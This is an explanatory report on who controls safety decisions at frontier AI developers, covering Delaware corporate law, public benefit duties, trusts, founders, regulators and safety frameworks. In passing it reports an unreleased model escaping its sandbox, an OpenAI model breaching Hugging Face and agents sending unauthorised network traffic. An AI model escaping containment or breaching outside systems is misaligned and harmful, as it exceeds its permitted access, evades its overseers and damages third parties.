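# Who controls safety decisions at a frontier AI developer, and what dissenters can do

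## Safety decisions, company law and the people with a stake

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known examples. A developer makes a safety decision whenever it decides whether a model is safe enough to train further, test, release or keep on sale, or changes the rules for making those decisions. Developers usually set out these rules in a safety framework, a policy that lists the risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a risk threshold.

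Legally, a company's board of directors controls its safety decisions, but in practice the board leaves many of them to executives. Some people with a stake in the outcome want the policy changed but lack the votes or authority to change it. These dissenters can include directors, stockholders, founders, employees and trustees, and they may want more caution or less. Their chances of success depend a good deal on which decision they object to, because someone with a say over one safety decision often has none over another.

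### Four kinds of safety decision

A developer can stop a training run partway, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). According to the same report, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models, the first long stage of their training, by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Outsiders mostly learn of decisions like these when the company chooses to announce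 them.

Releasing a model is a more public step and involves more people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its own standards. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be" reviewed and overseen by its Safety Advisory Group and by the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. This wording leaves open which cases reach either body.

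When a model breaks into something it should not have, only the people with access to the systems can act at once, and directors may hear of it afterwards. In July 2026, an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident soon affected other decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that August, cited both the breach and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability as signs of growing risk.

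OpenAI also began to rewrite its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Amending a framework attracts less notice than holding back a model, but it probably matters more because the new text governs every later decision. If a committee may block a release only when a model crosses a threshold, whoever can change the threshold can expand or remove the committee's power to block releases without overruling it.

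Having a say in one decision does not give a person a say in the next. An engineer on a training run may be the first to see a warning sign and still have no vote on release. A stockholder elects the directors but may never hear that the run took place. A cloud company that resells the model might decline to offer it, if its contract allows, but has no part in drafting the framework.

### What Delaware law gives the board

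Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's General Corporation Law governs who may make its decisions. Under section 141(a), in Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. A charter can give some of the board's powers to another person, grant one director more votes than another, or let the holders of a special class of shares elect their own directors.

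Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders cannot order the company to delay a release, even if they hold most of the votes. The law textbook Open Casebook states that shareholders have no right to manage a company's daily operations. A majority holder who wants a different safety policy has to persuade the directors or replace them.

Unless the charter or bylaws set another rule, a majority of directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a motion; if all seven attend, it takes four. The board may give a committee nearly all its powers, including, in principle, power over releases, but a committee cannot amend the bylaws or approve anything that the statute requires to be submitted to stockholders. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers such as the chief executive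 hold office. An executive who approves a model therefore uses delegated authority, which the board can ordinarily take back.

Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove them with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, removal requires cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If a class of shares elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Stockholders also vote on a short list of major changes: amending the charter, merging, selling all or substantially all of the assets, and dissolving the company. None of the four safety decisions is on that list. A safety framework is ordinarily a company policy, so the board, or the executives it has delegated this to, can rewrite it without a stockholder vote.

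Fiduciary duty constrains directors by requiring them to act with loyalty and care towards the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty covers conflicts of interest, and the duty of care covers how well directors inform themselves. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, pairs these duties with the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Judges applying that rule will not normally decide for themselves whether a release was reckless or a delay wasteful. Section 141(e) of the statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitably chosen experts. This gives some influence to the people who write a model's risk assessment, because the board is protected in relying on their report in good faith whether it is optimistic or gloomy.

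### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as far as this advances the financial interests of stockholders. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

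This duty is weaker than it sounds. Under section 365(b), a director owes members of the public no duty on account of their interest in the stated benefit or the effect of the company's conduct on them. Only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under a safe harbour in the same subsection, a balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested.

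The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the safe harbour in *Drakes Landing* on 29 July 2026. The law firm Cooley analysed the case in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, was running short of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue loan with a right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors who had approved the deal, arguing that the committee had barely looked for a better one.

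When control of a conventional company is sold, the *Revlon* standard requires a process reasonably designed to get stockholders the best available price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard cannot govern directors of a PBC, who must balance three interests. He left open whether a modified form of close review might apply to a PBC, and dismissed the suit under the safe harbour. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and attacked only its search for a better price. They never claimed that it had failed to inform itself about the public benefit or the other people affected.

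*Drakes Landing* was a trial court decision about a rescue loan, so it bears on AI safety only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because the safe harbour covers any decision that involves the balance. A PBC board that holds a model back for more testing, at a cost to stockholders, can claim its protection. So can a board that releases the model on the ground that wide access benefits people and revenue pays for research. The PBC form therefore gives directors room to be cautious but gives dissenters very little power to compel caution. At least every two years, the company must give stockholders a statement assessing how well it has promoted its public benefit. The public sees that statement only if the company publishes it, which the charter or bylaws may require.

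### Who has a stake, and what each group holds

These are the usual positions, before any special terms in a charter or contract.

| Group | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Authority over the company, through majority vote | Individual power to decide |
| Executives | Delegated authority and the fullest information | Secure tenure |
| Founders | Shares, often senior posts, sometimes extra votes | A right to decide merely as founders |
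| Investors | Money and votes, sometimes board seats | Authority to give orders |
| Cloud partners | Computing capacity, contracts, often a large investment | Votes in proportion to their money |
| Employees | Labour and first-hand knowledge of the models | Formal authority |
| Mission trustees | Power to choose directors, rights to information | Management of the company |
| The public | Exposure to harm, and to any benefit | Votes, inside information, a duty owed to them |

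Special terms can widely separate share ownership, voting power and the right to appoint directors, as Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed. The seven co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, yet a company they control holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) noted. Libnanews' *Anthropic* concludes that, for any decision there, one has to ask who can assemble a majority of votes and who appoints the directors concerned.

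Investors got comparatively little formal say for their money. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The German-language report *Anthropic-IPO* notes that technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google invested a further $26 billion alongside the listing and received non-voting shares. Such shares generally convert to voting stock when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Ordinary investors get one vote per share, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company warning them that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests.

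Venture capital investors in a typical startup have more influence. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the standard bargain, in which investors take board seats and preferred shares that give them influence over hiring and firing senior managers and over any sale of the company. Suppliers can influence a company's decisions without holding any shares. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Delaying a model does not by itself cancel those bills, so anyone who argues for a long delay has to take them into account.

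Anthropic's trustees and employees have less familiar kinds of holdings. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the trust's original 2023 design, on which they advised the company as outside counsel. The trustees elect directors, receive advance notice of certain key actions and may request information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can withhold some of that information, for instance to protect customer confidentiality. Employees have a share class that votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

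### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the source of the standard terms for what a dissatisfied person can do. It describes exit and voice as two ways in which managers find out that an organisation is failing. In exit, customers stop buying or members leave, and the loss of revenue or membership pushes management to look for the fault. In voice, people complain to management, to some authority above it, or to anyone who will listen. Within a company, exit means leaving one's job or selling one's stake, while voice covers voting, arguing, protesting and suing. A threat to resign combines the two. A stockholder's exit is weaker than a customer's in one respect, because selling shares on the market takes no money out of the company and only changes who holds them. Three researchers used voice when they wrote to OpenAI's directors and safety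 committees, asking the company to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor. According to reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, OpenAI dismissed all three and denied any connection with their safety concerns.

### An example with numbers

A hypothetical developer is worth $100 billion and has seven directors and one class of shares, each carrying one vote and an equal claim on the company's value. Holders of 30% of the votes want every release delayed until outside reviewers have examined the model. The delay would cost 2% of the company's value, or $2 billion. Holders of the other 70% oppose it.

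The dissenters own shares worth $30 billion and would bear $600 million of the policy's $2 billion cost. The other $1.4 billion would fall on people who do not want the policy. The board decides on releases, so the dissenters need the votes of four of the seven directors if all attend, but stockholders holding 70% of the votes would rather elect directors who refuse the policy. If the company is a public benefit corporation, an informed and disinterested board could lawfully either accept the cost for the sake of the public benefit or decline to.

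Now suppose that the company already requires outside review, and that the 30% want to loosen this safeguard while the other 70% oppose the change. Loosening it would cost the company 2% of its value, perhaps because wary customers would leave. By the same arithmetic, the dissenters would bear $600 million of the loss and the majority $1.4 billion, and the dissenters would still need four directors.

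## The arguments over who should decide

Delaware law gives the board the power to release a frontier model or hold it back, but it doesn't settle whether the board, or the people who choose it, should have that power. Even these companies' executives say they should not decide everything alone. Most of the disagreement is over who should make the final decision when a company wants to proceed and someone else objects, or when it holds back and others want it to proceed.

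### Executives and founders

The case for leaving safety decisions to a company's leaders rests on their knowledge, speed and commitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents much of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company that also succeeds commercially can then lead its rivals to take more care. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that those employers nearly always become more interested in the practice.

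In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that its seven co-founders, who together control just over half of general stockholder votes, are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to the filing, as The Straits Times reported, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could put its computing power into research and safety. These decisions show that the founders have sometimes turned down revenue, though the company picked the examples itself. The founders have also pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but their charities would still gain.

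The Guardrails Alliance has called the founders' control a power grab. Anthropic described itself differently in its early years. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* portrayed the founders as ceding control of the board to experts with a limited financial interest in the company. The founders have not taken back that control, since the trust still elects four of the seven directors, but they now hold a majority of the general stockholder vote in addition to their executive posts.

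A critic can object to this arrangement without doubting the founders' sincerity. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei believes his own warnings. But he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues more narrowly in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts.

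Amodei concedes much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that society must have a say in how people use the technology. He wants government rules that bind every developer, but Lawfare quotes him advising governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". He and Karpf therefore disagree mainly about who designs the rules and how far they reach.

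### Ordinary stockholders

Stockholders have money at risk, and they can punish a board that answers to them if results are poor. They sometimes want more caution than executives do. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, the owner of Facebook, which for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. Listening to those shareholders might have cost the company less.

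Stockholders can lose only the value of their shares, but an accident can cost other people far more. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can gain $5 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% risk of an accident that bankrupts it and does $1 trillion of damage. The stockholders' expected gain is 99% of $5 billion minus 1% of $100 billion, which is $3.95 billion. For society, stockholders included, the expected result is $4.95 billion minus 1% of $1 trillion, a loss of $5.05 billion. Stockholders would rationally favour a release that makes the world poorer on average. So would executives and employees who own many shares and think only of their value.

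This calculation can change for an investor who owns shares across the whole economy. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest pension funds and asset managers own shares in nearly every large company, including the many that now use AI in their own decisions. If the accident damages those companies, the fund loses money on its other holdings. Such funds therefore have a financial reason to ask hard questions, but the paper observes that investors have so far mostly rewarded speed.

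### Trustees and nonprofits

One remedy is to give the decision to people who make no money from it. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, OpenAI tried this first, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, helped design a structure in which directors had no duty to increase profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a similar purpose.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. Having no financial interest in the company did not help the directors prevail over people who had one. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine something similar happening at Anthropic.

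Trustees can also be too cautious. A trustee who doesn't benefit from a release isn't harmed by delaying it needlessly, but other people can die because of the delay. For example, blocking a useful medical model could harm patients who need it. Amodei cites his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a reason for urgency.

### Employees

Engineers and researchers usually see the evidence first. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that OpenAI engineers noticed some of the unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, about two months before an audit revealed its wider significance. This supports giving engineers more authority, but only up to a point, because they did not at first understand what they had found.

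Employees who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of model training, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods, stayed, though he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A vote among employees would have to settle such disagreements. It would also give power to people who often own shares. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff sided with the chief executive against the directors.

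A more modest proposal would let any employee halt work without giving the workforce control of the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the model from Toyota, where any production worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. At an AI developer this would favour caution, since a single employee could stop a release but not force one.

### Governments and the public

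Most people whom a dangerous model might harm neither own shares in the company nor work there, and they never agreed to the risk. US Senator Bernie Sanders based a bill on this argument. He told Common Dreams that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that the American people must be able to slow it down (*Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*).

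Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would levy a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The companies would pay in shares, which a public fund would hold. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), the president would nominate a seven-member commission, subject to Senate confirmation, that would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. Trump and Altman have also shown interest in a public stake in AI, but Altman's company proposed a fund that would share the proceeds of growth, which is much less than a say in running the business.

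Owning half the shares would give the commission less control over safety than it seems. Stockholders cannot order a delay under present Delaware law, so the commission would have to act mainly through its votes for directors. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of votes would still outweigh the commission's unless the new law overrode their special share. The fund would also have its own financial interest. Sanders expects it to hold about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, and a long delay might reduce those payments. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing, and noted that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, caps its holdings at 10% of any public company.

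Regulation would give the public a say without public ownership. OpenAI supported this approach in a June 2026 report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The report said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. Amodei agrees that governments need power but doubts they can act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* explains that Amodei still proposes letting government block or revoke the deployment of a model that fails safety tests. Ojha worries that big laboratories can afford the lawyers and auditors such a system requires, while smaller ones struggle with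 the cost. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further and predicts a cartel that would benefit Anthropic.

Governments may also be unwilling to slow AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September appeal with "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese state media called the appeal an attempt to curb China's development. A president with Trump's view could appoint a commission or regulator that pressed companies to release models sooner. But the White House has already temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, so a government with suitable powers can act against a particular model while it is still current.

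In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, proposed a standards body involving both industry and government. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* compared it to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. Developers would share frontier models with the body 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'* reported that the board would include independent technical experts and that Altman called the plan thoughtful. Industry would pay for the body, which could also coordinate a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Ramos objects partly to that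 funding, because she thinks the plan would give companies too much influence over their own overseer.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes that government license several competing private overseers instead of running one itself. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He points to rules that defined frontier models by fixed thresholds, which missed a new generation of reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. Under his plan, developers could volunteer for certification by one of these private overseers, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. People harmed by such misuse would lose the chance to sue a wealthy company.

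### Four tests for a decision-maker

These arguments suggest four tests. A good decision-maker has the relevant information, gains nothing from a wrong decision, can lose the position for deciding badly, and can act before it is too late. A wrong decision can be a needless delay or a reckless release.

| Candidate | Information | Gain from a wrong decision | Removal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
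| Executives and founders | The fullest | Higher share value or market position from a reckless release | By the board, though founders may help choose it | Hours |
| Ordinary stockholders | Mostly what the company publishes | Higher share value, with a limit on losses | Nobody can vote them out | Usually weeks or months |
| Trustees or a nonprofit | Largely what the company passes on | No profit, but little personal cost from delay | Depends on their founding documents | Slow if they can only choose directors |
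| Employees | First-hand, often partial | Higher share value for those with equity | The company can dismiss individuals | Hours, if they may halt work |
| Government | What companies disclose or the law obtains | National advantage, revenue or popularity | Voters can remove elected leaders | Slow, unless it already has the power |

No candidate passes all four tests. The people who know most tend to have a financial interest in the company, because companies pay them partly in shares. The threat of removal can keep decision-makers honest, but it can also make them give in to pressure. OpenAI's directors were independent enough to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but they were too exposed to pressure to prevent his return.

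The importance of each test also depends on the decision. When a model breaks out of its test environment, someone with access to the systems has to act within hours, even if that person owns shares in the company. A change to the safety framework can usually wait a few weeks, so there is much less reason to leave it to people who profit from a looser framework.

### What it takes to say no

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, asks whether anybody has real control at all, rather than picking one ideal decision-maker. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt an action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They must also answer for failing to use this capacity when they should. Under this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or recommend does not have control,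 and neither does an executive who can switch off a model but learns of the problem too late.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to stop a decision, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
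3. What should happen once AI systems produce new AI more quickly than people can review the results?

An adequate answer must name the person who owns the decision, not just a committee or job title, and give the date the arrangement took or will take effect. It must include a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The paper describes an untried power to stop as "a claim, not a fact", so the answer must also describe a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

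Many familiar assurances fail this standard. OpenAI says its safety bodies "may" review a decision, but not who must. Amodei promised that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, without specifying whose belief counts or what evidence would change it. OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 does better on the fourth requirement, because it at least showed that the company can stop.

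A successful test still proves only that the stop works, and the person with the power to use it may not dare to when billions of dollars depend on the result. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A named person who expects the blame for any accident may also refuse every difficult release, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. The authors therefore want reviewers to judge how the person reached the decision, given the information available at the time, and not only how it turned out. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the kind of record they recommend.

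### When rivals carry on

A named person with effective power to halt work can do so at only one company. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change who leads the field, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026).

How far this weakens the case for stopping depends on how rivals respond. If four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If one stops and the other three carry on as before, it falls to about 3.0%. But if the three speed up to win the absent company's customers, and the risk from each rises above about 1.33%, a catastrophe becomes more likely than if all four had carried on as before.

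A named decision-maker can be enough to prevent harm from one company's own model. If someone at OpenAI had stopped the agents in time, the break-in at Hugging Face would not have happened, whatever Anthropic or Google was doing. Slowing the whole field also depends on other companies. Elon Musk drew a similar distinction when he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public.

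A joint slowdown requires each company to know that the others have slowed. Anthropic thinks this is harder than verifying an arms treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond by citing the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. That agreement shows that bitter rivals can accept inspection, but not how to find a hidden training run.

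Under this proposal, a company would first publish who holds each power, how long its models take to build and how long independent reviewers take to check them. It could do this alone and without slowing down. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop certain training runs and releases, but only once an agreed number of laboratories had signed, so that no company had to bind itself first. A laboratory that faced a stop on years of work could still withdraw or move abroad. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would therefore insist on supervision as a condition of doing business, until a law could bind the companies that refused to sign.

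## Executives, written safety policies and committees that can stop a release

Executives make the first decision on a release at every large AI developer, under a safety framework that the company wrote and can change. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can overrule them. Anyone who objects to a release therefore needs to know who can reverse the decision and who can change the framework before the next one.

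### From test results to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 divides the work into three steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and describe the safeguards they propose.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
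3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware confirm that the company's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

The Safety Advisory Group sees much of the evidence but cannot block a release. If the chief executive releases a model against the group's advice, its members can only hope that the committee intervenes. Members who want a model released sooner cannot force that either, because the chief executive can hold back a model that the group has cleared, and the committee has no stated power to make him release it.

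Everyone later in the process relies on the testers' results, so it matters who the testers are and how secure their jobs are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI began to ask for more evidence during training as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The ideal is a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still writing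 the framework to codify it. A safety case would help objectors by putting the company's reasoning in writing, where reviewers can look for weak steps, but it would not give objectors a vote.

Anthropic's process was shorter under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025. Staff reported on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether to proceed. When a model needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying it, but they did not need the consent of either. The board could still have stopped them, while the trust could only have complained or later changed the directors it elects.

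Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its safety decisions go up through the management of a much larger company. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff test models against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. Early versions of the framework named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body. Google's own people are involved at every step, and Google can amend the framework without outside approval.

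Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave senior decision-makers the final say, after a review by researchers and other specialists. Meta committed to withhold any model it rated "high" risk, and to stop developing any it rated "critical", until safeguards reduced the risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its 2025 framework to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. Naming an owner makes it easier to assign blame afterwards, but does not by itself give anyone the power to overrule the chief executive.

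### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards could not keep up with the dangers of its models. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

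As a result, two equally dangerous models can now be treated differently. Anthropic may have to hold a model back if it is a year ahead of its nearest rival, but may go ahead if its lead is only a month, because a pause would mostly hand that lead to someone else. The old pledge depended mainly on whether the safeguards were adequate, which the company's own testers could help to judge. The new condition also requires Anthropic to estimate how far along other companies are, much of which they keep secret.

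Under the policy in force before the change, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, the board of directors approved them, and the company consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A majority of directors was therefore enough to approve an amendment, and stockholders had no vote.

An objector's options depended on their job. The Responsible Scaling Officer was in the best position, because the ordinary procedure required that officer's name on the proposal. But the officer was an executive, and the company could have appointed someone more willing. A director could vote against the change and try to persuade enough colleagues to defeat it. A trustee could object during the consultation, but the board could still approve the amendment. The trust had more power afterwards, because it could in time elect directors willing to restore the pledge.

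Employees could argue or resign. They could also report breaches confidentially under the policy, but this was little use against an amendment, because changing the policy by the proper procedure does not breach it. A stockholder who sued would have had to overcome the safe harbour for public benefit corporations, and a sensible person could accept the argument that a lone pause only helps less careful rivals.

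Whoever controls the board can use the same procedure to make the policy stricter or looser. Four of the seven directors could restore the pledge at any time. The founders hold a majority of general stockholder votes, but this gives them no direct vote on that decision.

Anthropic dropped the pledge but still delayed pretraining by six weeks later in 2026. However, an employee who wanted a longer delay could no longer argue that refusing it would break the company's promise. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will host outside evaluators on its own, but will not do more to pace its development unless the whole industry does.

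### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company can also weaken a safety framework by leaving it in place and writing a second one with weaker promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with the European Union's code of practice for AI. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, accuses OpenAI of putting its weaker promises in the new framework and leaving the stronger ones in its Preparedness Framework.

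The differences are considerable:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "Critical" capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such assignment |
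| Models that only employees use | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |

Even if OpenAI broke a promise that the newer document does contain, a $1 million penalty would be small for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. Bad publicity or a court order would probably worry the company more.

The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 had not updated it for 17 months. The framework does not mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, or that the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release. It contains no safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, because OpenAI had planned to write those before any model reached that level.

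OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. The designation means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days before that publication. The company described safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and extra monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these when it needed them. The safeguards may still be stricter than anything OpenAI would have written in 2025, but critics inside and outside the company had no earlier standard to compare them with.

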